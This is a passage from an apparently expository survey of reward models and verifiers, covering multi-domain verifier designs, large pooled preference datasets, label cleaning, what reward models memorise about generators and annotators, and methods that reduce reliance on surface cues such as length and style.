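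A developer whose pooled model performs poorly can test for these causes by retraining it twice, once with the source named in the prompt and once at a larger size. If naming the source restores accuracy, the labels from different sources probably contradict each other. If only the larger size does, limited capacity is the more likely cause. If neither run helps but a student model of the same size can learn from separate specialist models, the developer should change the training method.

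## Evaluation models built to cover many tasks

Su and colleagues trained one judge on three domains together, and it was less accurate than three specialists, each trained on one domain. But nobody can train a specialist for every subject a chatbot handles, so developers of general evaluators pool data from dozens of subjects or tasks and hope that skill at judging carries over to tasks outside the data. In the published comparisons, correcting the labels has usually helped more than adding sources. How much a model gains from broader training data also depends on the model's form.

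### Four designs on 14 subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of verifier on the same questions. They tested outcome-level and step-level verifiers, each in a discriminative form that outputs a probability directly and a generative form that writes a rationale before its verdict.

The discriminative outcome-level model reads the question and the whole solution and outputs the probability p that the answer is right. Its loss is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. The discriminative step-level model outputs a probability of correctness after each step. It is trained on each solution only up to the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after a mistake is also wrong. The solution's score is its lowest step score.

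The generative outcome-level model writes a rationale that ends in "Yes" or "No". Its score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), averaged over ten rationales. The generative step-level model marks each step correct or incorrect, stops at the first incorrect one, and then gives a final "Yes" or "No". The same formula turns this final answer into a score.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question and 14 subject categories, including law, history, health and engineering. The openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, for a total of 84,098 solutions. The outcome labels came from the answer key. For the step labels, a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters was given the correct answer and marked the first bad step. The generative models also trained on rationales. QwQ-32B, a reasoning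 model, wrote four for each solution, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that agreed with the labels.

Five language models then wrote 16 solutions to each of 2,063 test questions. Each verifier, built on a 14-billion-parameter base model, picked one solution per question. The table shows the percentage of correct picks. Majority vote means taking the most common answer without a verifier.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative, outcome | Discriminative, step | Generative, outcome | Generative, step |
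|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative outcome-level model performed best with every generator, two to five points ahead of the next best design. Its lead was largest on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, which generated the training data. On solutions by the much stronger 70-billion-parameter Llama, the discriminative models were hardly better than a majority vote, while the generative outcome-level model still improved on it by four points.

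Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative step-level design is not competitive. When the verifiers chose among only four solutions, it averaged 60.9% over the five generators, compared with 62.5% for the discriminative outcome-level model. With 16 solutions, though, the three losing designs were nearly equal, at 65.4% to 65.6%.

The generative outcome-level model was not notably weaker than the other designs in any of the 14 subject categories. Lee and colleagues also tested the verifiers on three exams not used in training. The generative outcome-level model did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both generative designs clearly beat the discriminative ones on the medical and law exams.

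Earlier work had favoured step-level models, but mostly on mathematics. When Lee and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people labelled every step, the discriminative step-level model also beat the outcome-level one. The advantage disappeared on the 14 subjects, where a language model had labelled the steps.

### What more subjects added

To measure how much training on many subjects helps, Lee and colleagues also trained each design on one subject at a time and tested it on that subject. The discriminative models were much less accurate after this training than after training on all 14 subjects. The generative models lost little accuracy, and in some subjects they improved.

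The discriminative model trained on all subjects may have outperformed the single-subject ones because of its breadth or because it had far more data. It learned from 84,098 solutions, compared with 7,806 for the law model and 1,275 for the history model. A fair test of breadth would keep the number of solutions fixed. The generative models probably needed less data because their base model could already write sensible critiques, whereas a discriminative model has to learn its scoring layer from scratch.

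*RoboReward* (2026) trains models to score robots' attempts at tasks. One version learned from RoboArena, which covers a single robot platform, plus demonstrations of successful attempts on other robots. Its error on RoboArena tests was nearly the same as that of the model trained on the full data mixture, but it did worse on the rest of the benchmark because it had seen too few kinds of failure on other robots and in other scenes.

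### How step errors accumulate

A step-level model has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject at least one step in 23% of flawless five-step solutions and 64% of flawless 20-step ones.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is right, given that all earlier steps were, and let û_t be the model's estimate. The probability that the whole solution is right is the product of the u_t, so the error in its logarithm is a sum over the T steps:

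Δ = Σ_t (log û_t − log u_t).

If the random part of each term has variance of at least σ² on average, and errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, then

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) T,

where ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel. With independent errors and σ = 0.1, the typical size of Δ is at least 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25 steps. An error of 0.5 means that the estimated probability is off by a factor of about 1.6.

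For outcome-level models, the corresponding theorem gives a limit that does not depend on T. However, it assumes that the variance of their error has a limit independent of length, so it does not prove that outcome-level models handle long solutions better. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which Lee and colleagues sorted test solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps to 14 or more. The step-level models got considerably worse relative to the outcome-level models as length increased.

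A comparison across 14 subjects gives weaker support. The generative step-level model's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with longer solutions (correlation −0.61). The correlation was −0.06 for the discriminative step-level model and 0.32 and 0.40 for the outcome-level models, but with so few subjects, chance alone could easily produce any of these last three.

Long solutions also contain more recoveries, in which the writer makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer. Step-level models learn to treat every step after a mistake as wrong, so they reject these solutions. In ProcessBench, a set of math solutions with human step labels, recoveries make up 15.3% of cases. Enlarging the verifier from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the outcome-level models better on recoveries and the step-level models worse, perhaps because a larger model learns the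 false assumption more thoroughly.

Lee and colleagues tested whether outcome-level models do well on recoveries simply by recognising the right final answer. When they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the models' scores fell sharply, so the models must have been using the reasoning as well.

### Noisy step labels and missing long solutions

Outcome labels from an answer key have almost no errors, but step labels in law or medicine are expensive to collect from people, and language models make mistakes when they produce them. To estimate the effect of such mistakes, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the human step labels in PRM800K. The discriminative step-level model deteriorated quickly as they flipped more labels, while the generative one was much more robust.

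The generative step-level model's trouble on the 14 subjects seems to come partly from how its training rationales were filtered. An outcome-level rationale was kept if its one verdict matched the answer key, but a step-level rationale had to match the label of every step up to the first error, which is harder for long solutions. The filter kept 28% of step-level rationales, mostly about short solutions, and 51% of outcome-level ones. Lee and colleagues measured how much solution lengths differed between training and test data with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps by which lengths would have to change to make the two distributions equal. The distance was 3.1 steps for the step-level rationales and 0.5 for the outcome-level ones. In engineering, where solutions are long, it was 12.7 steps, and in history it was 0.6. The generative step-level model generally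 gained less in subjects where the distance was larger.

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the noisy labels and the filter in separate runs. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model, replaced about 60% of the step labels. In the other, they loosened the filter. About 45% of the rationales survived in each run, and the looser filter also cut the mismatch to 2.0 steps. Each change raised the accuracy of the generative step-level model, which had trailed the outcome-level model by 5.8 points, by only 0.6 points. Much of the gap therefore remains unexplained, though neither repair was complete.

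### What the comparison does not control

All four designs used the same base models and questions, but the generative models also learned from rationales written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, while the discriminative models received only labels. Some of the generative models' advantage may therefore come from QwQ-32B's knowledge rather than from their design. The outcome-level generative model was trained on 171,780 rationales and the step-level one on 94,156.

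The generative models also used far more computation at test time. Scoring one solution took 0.057 seconds with the generative outcome-level model and 0.0005 seconds with a discriminative model. Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative models when time or computing power is limited. They did not test whether a much larger discriminative model using the same amount of computation would perform as well as the generative models.

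The verifiers' LoRA adapters also had different settings. This probably did not favour the generative designs, since the discriminative models lost about two points when they used the generative models' settings. All four designs learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to judges trained like those of Su and colleagues. Nearly all the evidence on the 14 subjects comes from multiple-choice questions. A generative verifier can answer such a question itself and compare its letter with the one given, which it can't do with an essay.

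### A hundred tasks in one format

In the earlier *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) aimed for breadth by gathering 5.3 million human judgements from public datasets and organising them into 102 tasks. The tasks include choosing the better of two responses, giving a rating, and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an article supports everything in its summary. They trained PaLM-2-24B, a Google language model, on this collection to produce a judge called FLAMe.

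Every example has the same layout of instructions, material to judge, and expected verdict. Vu and Krishna's team wrote the instructions from the original annotators' guidelines, spending three to four hours on each dataset. Stating each source's rule in the input directly addresses preference shift. One dataset could supply several tasks. For example, HelpSteer's correctness ratings formed one task and its verbosity ratings another.

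The datasets varied widely in size, so Vu and colleagues weighted each task by its number of examples, up to a cap of 65,536. A task with a million examples would appear about 6.6 times as often as one with 10,000, instead of 100 times.

FLAMe scored 86.0% on RewardBench, compared with 62.9% for PaLM-2-24B before this training. On a set of fact-checking benchmarks, it rose from 54.8% to 81.1%. But it fell from 54.2% to 53.6% on judging poems and stayed at 48.3% on judging paraphrases. The improvement was largest where the training collection had plenty of similar tasks. In RewardBench's reasoning category, the score rose from 45.2% to 94.7%, and FLAMe had trained on many pairs of correct and faulty solutions and programs. Because the base model had none of this training, the comparison can't separate the benefit of using 102 tasks from the benefit of learning to judge at all.

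Vu and colleagues then adjusted the mixture to do better on RewardBench. They trained a separate copy of a partly trained FLAMe on each task for 3,000 steps, then rated the task from −1 (harmful) to 2 (helpful) for its effect on each RewardBench category. Generally helpful tasks got a weight of 100,000, tasks that helped one category got 30,000 for that category, and the rest got 3,000. These weights add up, so a generally helpful task that was also especially good for two categories got 160,000. The tasks that helped most in the three weakest categories got 200,000.

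A new model trained with these weights reached 87.0% on RewardBench after seeing about a twenty-fifth as many examples as FLAMe. This score is biased upward because Vu and colleagues chose the weights using RewardBench itself, which has no separate development set. They argue that solid results on other benchmarks rule out overfitting. On those 11 benchmarks, however, the reweighted model was worse than FLAMe on seven and better on three, and it averaged 60.8% compared with FLAMe's 63.9%. Its shorter training may explain some of this gap.

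Even a very small change to the training mixture can affect performance. Another version of FLAMe was trained for 50 extra steps on about 400 examples from four datasets covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its RewardBench score rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, but its accuracy at judging continuations of a text fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. The continuation test is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point drop.

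### Cleaner labels compared with more sources

FLAMe's collection relied on existing human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that most public preference labels are of little use until someone checks them. They collected 40 million response pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained scalar reward models on the pairs they kept, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

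In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs using search engines, language models and code execution. A reward model trained on the data so far was then tested on these pairs. For each pair it got wrong, the program fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right with confidence p, the program fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so one at 90% confidence and four at 60%. Language models labelled the fetched pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

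The second stage was automated. A pair was kept if the reward model from the first stage agreed with its original label; otherwise, language models labelled it again. A separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs provided a further check.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether checking the pairs helped, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

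Most of the gain depended on careful human work. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. In another test, annotation added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had written guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 when they could also use the search engines and other tools.

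Checking the labels also reduces preference shift between sources, because the pipeline removes or reverses labels that conflict with a single human-checked standard. Reversing labels from the discarded pool and adding those pairs back raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8% to 88.6%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not check the reversed pairs by hand, and they acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

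Two comparisons separate the effect of the data from that of the base model. An earlier Skywork model averaged 69.1% on the same seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for the new one. Both models used Llama 3.1 8B and the same form of reward model, but the earlier one was trained on a much smaller dataset, so the new data probably explains most of the 17-point gain. Training Qwen3-8B on the same 26 million pairs gave only 79.3%. A developer who changed the data and the base model together could easily attribute 6.5 points to the data that came from the base model.

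The high scores could also come from overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five words and found no further contamination. These searches would miss reworded problems. The training data could plausibly contain some, because several of the benchmarks draw on popular problem sets that developers also use to generate training data.

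The mixture also covers tasks and languages unevenly, despite its many sources. Information-seeking questions make up 40% of it and coding 33%, while creative writing makes up 4% and role playing 0.4%. More than 95% of the pairs are in English.

### Criteria written for each input

A generative reward model can handle a new task by first writing criteria for judging responses to it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for each prompt, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. Training used GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

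Principles help only if they are good. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat pairs went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only principles that had led to a correct verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%. This filter used the right answers, which a model working alone would not have, so the result indicates only how much good principles could add. In the trained DeepSeek-GRM, removing the principles lowered the average over four benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.5%.

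The data mixture had an even larger effect. The first training stage combined critiques with general instruction data, which teaches a model to follow requests, not to evaluate. The version without this general data had the lowest score in the tests of this stage, at 63.3% compared with 68.8%. A judge's ability to handle many tasks seems to depend partly on broad skills that training on judgements alone can weaken.

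Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a scalar model from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, using all the compatible data. The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks. The preference and correctness columns are two parts of the PPE benchmark. The preference part uses human votes on chat responses, and the correctness part uses answers that a program can check.

| Model | RewardBench | Preference | Correctness | RMB |
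|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar baseline, 27 billion | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best of 32 critiques | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 |

The third row adds up the scores from the 16 critiques, out of 32, that a second reward model rated highest. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar models have stronger biases towards particular domains. Their own scalar baseline fits that description, leading by seven points on correctness and trailing by 11 on RMB. But the smaller Skywork model is also scalar and leads on all four, so a scalar model can be both broad and accurate if its labels are good enough.

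Scalar models still trail reasoning models on tasks that require working something out. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) but lost on code (78.6% to 100%) and reasoning (75.5% to 89.8%). Reasoning models have improved a lot since then.

Work on generative judges in 2026 has continued to improve the training signal without adding many sources. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the judge an extra reward for the quality of its critique, based on critiques that people wrote for HelpSteer3. With the data and other settings unchanged, this reward raised the average over seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, but its seven results average 63.4%.) *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge on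 just 30,000 examples from five datasets covering chat, code, mathematics, safety and instruction following.

### Checking against a reference answer

A verifier needs to transfer much less knowledge across subjects if it is given the right answer. Suppose an exam question has the reference answer "the blood becomes more viscous", and a response concludes that the blood thickens. With the reference, the verifier only has to check that the two phrases mean the same thing, rather than judge whether the medicine is correct. That check is similar in medicine, law and economics, although it still requires some subject knowledge, such as that aspirin is acetylsalicylic acid.

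Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, built a 7-billion-parameter verifier of this kind. It takes the question, the reference answer and the last line of a response, and outputs whether the two answers match. The training questions came from school mathematics and college exams in at least 48 subjects. While a language model was being trained with reinforcement learning, it wrote four responses to each of 40,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged all 160,000. Because the responses changed as the first model improved, the verifier was trained on a wider range of mistakes and formats than a fixed model would have produced.

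Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, rarely disagreed about such judgements. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in the other subjects. Agreement was as good across dozens of subjects as in mathematics, as one would expect if comparing answers requires little subject knowledge.

Su, Yu and colleagues then used the verifier's judgements to train a policy and compared it with one trained on a simple rule that checks whether the reference answer appears in the response. After training on 100,000 examples, the policy trained with the verifier answered 35.0% of the college questions correctly, compared with 16.9% for the policy trained with the rule. The rule-trained policy had scored 26.2% after 20,000 examples and got worse with more training. Only 45% of these questions have a single-term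 numerical answer, so exact matching is unsuitable for many of them.

The out-of-distribution test used new policies trained on two collections that the verifier had never seen. On NaturalReasoning, policies reached 39.8% accuracy with the learned verifier and 29.4% with the rule. On WebInstruct, they reached 44.0% and 33.9%. Because these figures measure the policies' accuracy, they show that the verifier's rewards were useful on new questions, but not how often its judgements were right. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the policies and had also labelled the verifier's training data. If the verifier had inherited a tendency from that model to accept certain wrong answers, a policy that learned to give such answers would have scored well.

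A verifier that checks only a response's final answer against a reference gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. It also can't judge responses to requests for a poem or personal advice, which have no single right answer, so developers still need a reward model trained on human preferences for these requests.

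## What reward models memorise about their data sources

A preference dataset records what people liked, but it also contains traces of how it was built, such as which language models wrote the responses and how the annotators were recruited. Some of these traces predict the labels, so a reward model can lower its training loss by learning them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured this on two collections of human preferences.

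### Comparing models that saw a pair with models that did not

A reward model that gets a training pair right may have memorised it, or may be applying a general rule that it would have learned anyway. Counterfactual memorisation (CM) separates the two by comparing models that trained on the pair with models that did not. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l,

CM = E[P(y_w beats y_l) | pair in the training data] − E[P(y_w beats y_l) | pair held out],

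where P is the Bradley–Terry probability and E is the average over training runs.

Suppose models that trained on a pair give the winner a 90% chance on average, and models that never saw it give 40%. CM, the difference between these averages, is then 0.50, and models get this pair right only by memorising it. If the averages are 95% and 93%, CM is 0.02, and a general rule is enough to get the pair right. CM is also low if the averages are 35% and 32%, but the models then get the pair wrong whether or not they trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse both averages as well as the difference.

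The experiment trained 25 reward models per dataset, each on a different subset. Each preference pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. Holding out whole users kept a model from learning a held-out user's taste from that person's other choices. Each model started from Llama-3.2-1B and made three passes over the preference pairs. Held-out accuracy peaked after the first pass. The other two passes were meant to bring out memorisation, so a developer who stops at the peak would probably see less of it.

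One of the datasets, PRISM, is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' mixture of experts of the same name. It contains 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users. In the first turn of a conversation, users rated from 1 to 100 up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models. In later turns, both responses came from the model with the highest-rated response in the first turn. The English part of the other dataset, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States. They picked the best of four responses, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

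Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for properties of a pair that predict how the reward models treat it. They described the responses with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and whether the response refuses the request. They also included metadata on the generator, the user and the margin, which is how much more the user liked the winner. They trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and CM from the features and metadata. They then measured the importance of each group of features using Shapley values, which divide each prediction into one contribution per feature. The table shows the average size of the contributions, in the regression's units.

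| Features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, held out | PRISM, CM | COMMUNITY, seen | COMMUNITY, held out | COMMUNITY, CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| User background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

### Generator identity as a shortcut

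Generator identity was the strongest determinant of memorisation in PRISM. The reward models were never given a generator's name, so they must have identified it by its style. Their average scores ranked the 21 generators much as the users' ratings did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reward models' scores also followed their ranking more consistently than the users' ratings followed theirs. The correlation between a generator's average score when it won and its average score when it lost was 0.80 for the reward models and 0.69 for the users.

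Reward models did somewhat worse than usual on training pairs in which a response from an unpopular generator beat one from a popular generator, and much worse on such pairs that they had not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models associate a generator's style with quality and memorise the exceptions. When both responses came from the same generator, this cue was missing, and performance also fell, especially on training pairs.

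Another measure in the paper gives a different ranking. Generator identity alone explained 2% of the variation in CM, while the margin alone explained 21%. Identity seems to matter mainly in combination with other features.

A cue like this lowers the loss whenever it correlates with the labels. Suppose generator A beats generator B in 70% of the training pairs, and a reward model can distinguish their responses only by style. It minimises its loss by scoring A's style 0.85 higher than B's, which gives 70% accuracy and a loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 without the cue. Accuracy on an ordinary held-out test is also 70%, because the test pairs come from the same two generators.

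The developer might then replace A and B with newer models, C and D. If C writes like A but wins only 40% of its comparisons with D, accuracy falls to 40% and the loss rises to 0.87, even though the annotators' standards haven't changed. The cue also doesn't help when a single policy writes every response, as in reinforcement learning. Pooling sources can make the problem worse if some of them pair a strong generator with a weak one, because the cue then predicts the labels even better.

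Verhoeven and colleagues did not measure this loss, since their held-out pairs came from the same 21 generators. They recommend that benchmarks hold out some generators and user groups entirely. The same reasoning supports testing judges on models newer than their training data.

### A recruitment wave

COMMUNITY has only one generator, so its pairs offer no such cue. There, the margin was the most important feature for memorisation, followed by features describing the user. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, although these users' English and choice of topics were similar to everyone else's. They differed most in how they were recruited. Nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which COMMUNITY's makers ran to find less educated participants and which supplied about 13% of all users.

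The reward models could infer this metadata only from the users' prompts and choices. Verhoeven and colleagues treat it as an artefact of data collection, but education and recruitment wave overlap too much to tell from the data which one matters. If these users do have different preferences, the poor results may be the usual effect of pooling sources that disagree. Each reward model trained on most of the group's users and still did badly on the rest, which suggests that it memorised individual pairs rather than learning a rule for the group.

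### Memorising easy pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised clear cases more than close ones. Ideally, a model would handle clear cases with general rules and use memorisation for close ones. In PRISM, the wider the margin between the user's ratings, the more confident a model became after training on the pair. On held-out pairs, only an extreme margin made much difference to its confidence.

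Under the Bradley–Terry loss, widening a correct score gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 0.02 without changing which response ranks higher. Training can therefore keep lowering the average loss by widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

The PRISM result may partly come from the training loss, which for that dataset included the user's margin, a technique meant to produce wider score gaps for stronger preferences. The COMMUNITY models showed the same pattern without this term. But COMMUNITY has no ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated margins from how often different users agreed when shown the same prompt. Only about 2% of its conversations began with a prompt that the researchers supplied.

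Length, by contrast, had more influence on held-out pairs than on familiar ones. On new pairs, the models tended to score the longer or more complex response higher, and they had to memorise the cases where the shorter one won. In the PRISM pairs with the highest CM, the winning response was often very short, sometimes a single word. The models also scored responses that complied with the request higher, and they had to memorise cases where users preferred a refusal.

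### Model size and correlation

One billion parameters is small for a reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model from the same family, holding each pair out of two runs instead of five. The results correlated strongly with the originals, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on held-out pairs. This adds some confidence in the original results, but it is weak evidence about models above ten billion parameters.

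The regression is correlational. It explained 39% of the variation in CM in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY. Its features overlap, since popular generators also tend to win by wide margins, so the credit each feature gets depends partly on how the Shapley method divides what they share. Showing that a reward model relies on a cue requires changing the cue while keeping everything else fixed.

### Editing the surface of a response

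*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of change during training. For each pair, a program uses fixed rules to neutralise the winning response's formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while keeping its content. If the score gap changes a lot, the reward model was probably relying on these surface features, so the method gives the pair less weight.

Let m be the score gap on the original pair and m_k the gap when version k replaces the winner. The pair's sensitivity is

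s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of versions with m_k < 0),

where μ sets an extra penalty for versions that now lose to the other response. The pair's Bradley–Terry loss is then multiplied by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the original gap is 1.2 and two edited versions have gaps of 0.9 and 0.7, then s is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight. If the edited gaps are 0.1 and −0.3, the average change alone is 1.3, so the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The model does not train on the edited responses, which only set the weights.

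Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on three other benchmarks, with these results in percent:

| Test | 4 billion, standard | 4 billion, DynaCF | 8 billion, standard | 8 billion, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

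In the hard part of RM-Bench, the better response is concise and the worse one is detailed, so a model that favours detail does worse than chance. DynaCF raised the smaller model's accuracy to exactly 50%, which is chance level. It removed the bias on average, but the model still could not tell which of these responses was better.

When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the sensitivity scores only once, before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. Recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivity to the edits is a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems later.

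DynaCF can weaken only shortcuts that someone has written a rule for. A pair keeps its full weight if the rules produce no valid edit, and the method never edits the losing response. It can reduce reliance on a generator's headings, wordiness or stock phrases, but no rule changes the generator's choice of arguments or examples.

### Making the score depend on the prompt

Some shortcuts work because a reward model can often pick the better response without reading the prompt. If one response is fluent and the other is garbled, the fluent one is better for almost any request. In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that such pairs make a reward model more likely to ignore the prompt, which lowers its accuracy. *Lost in the Context* found that reward models often give only a small share of their attention to the prompt and overlook the parts that matter for judging the response.

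DARM adds a term to the training objective that increases the conditional mutual information between the prompt and the score, given the response. This measures how much can be learned about the prompt from the score when the response is already known. Suppose the response is "The capital is Canberra" and the prompt is equally likely to ask about Australia or New Zealand. If the model gives the response the same score for both prompts, the conditional mutual information is zero. If it gives 2 for Australia and −2 for New Zealand, the prompt can be determined from the score, so the conditional mutual information is one bit.

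Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that DARM scored responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both in and out of distribution, and that policies trained with it were better aligned.

DARM does not need a list of shortcuts. In principle it works against any cue found only in the response, including length and generator style, because a score based only on such a cue stays the same when the prompt changes. It offers less protection against cues in the prompt, such as traces of the recruitment wave. A score can also depend on the prompt through the offset c(x), which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. This offset can raise the conditional mutual information without changing any ranking.

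Two earlier methods also address reward scores that don't depend on the prompt. *RRM* (2024) adds responses written for other prompts to the training pairs, so that the data also includes polished responses that don't answer the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on both the response and the prompt.

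### Training on attribute ratings as well

A label that says only which response won does not explain why it won. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add ratings of separate qualities. Their model, SMORM, turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers f(x, y), called an embedding. One output layer, w_S, converts the embedding into an overall score, and another, W_M, predicts the ratings. The loss is

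−log σ(w_S · f(x, y_w) − w_S · f(x, y_l)) + ‖W_M f(x′, y′) − a‖²,

averaged over the data, where a is the list of human ratings for response y′ to prompt x′. The ratings come from HelpSteer2 and cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both terms train the same embedding, so it must represent correctness and verbosity separately even if they often go together in the preference pairs. The two kinds of data can come from different prompts, and the overall score works alone once training is finished.

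The next table compares models built on Gemma-2B and trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large pool of preference data. GRM is an earlier method that also trains the reward model to generate text. Accuracy is in percent, and the last two columns show results on out-of-distribution tests.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
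| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM, overall score | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

SMORM gained almost ten points over ordinary training on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only two on MT-Bench, where the ensemble did slightly better. With 40,000 training pairs, the gains were 7.1 and 3.9 points. Part of the improvement could come from HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated examples, which the other methods did not use. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues took both the preference pairs and the ratings from UltraFeedback. Joint training still raised the RewardBench average from 52.9% to 56.4%, so extra data is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

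Training on the preference pairs also improved the predicted ratings. In RM-Bench pairs where both responses have the same style, predicted verbosity should barely differ. The variance of this difference was 0.55 for a model trained only on HelpSteer2, and joint training reduced it to 0.08. When the ratings are combined into one score, errors about style can outweigh a real difference in correctness.

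Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a response's average predicted rating is at least c times its overall score, minus a constant ε. The main assumption is that ratings and overall preferences are positively correlated. The result gives only a minimum, so a higher overall score doesn't guarantee a higher average rating. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a response with an overall score of 4 must have an average rating of at least 1, and one with a score of 2 must have at least 0, but the second could still have the higher rating.

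Developers using this approach have to choose the qualities in advance and pay people to rate them. It is well suited to reducing a reward model's reliance on length, because the ratings include verbosity and complexity. The ratings don't include generator identity, so the method can reduce reliance on it only where a generator's style affects the rated qualities.

### Why generator style is hard to remove

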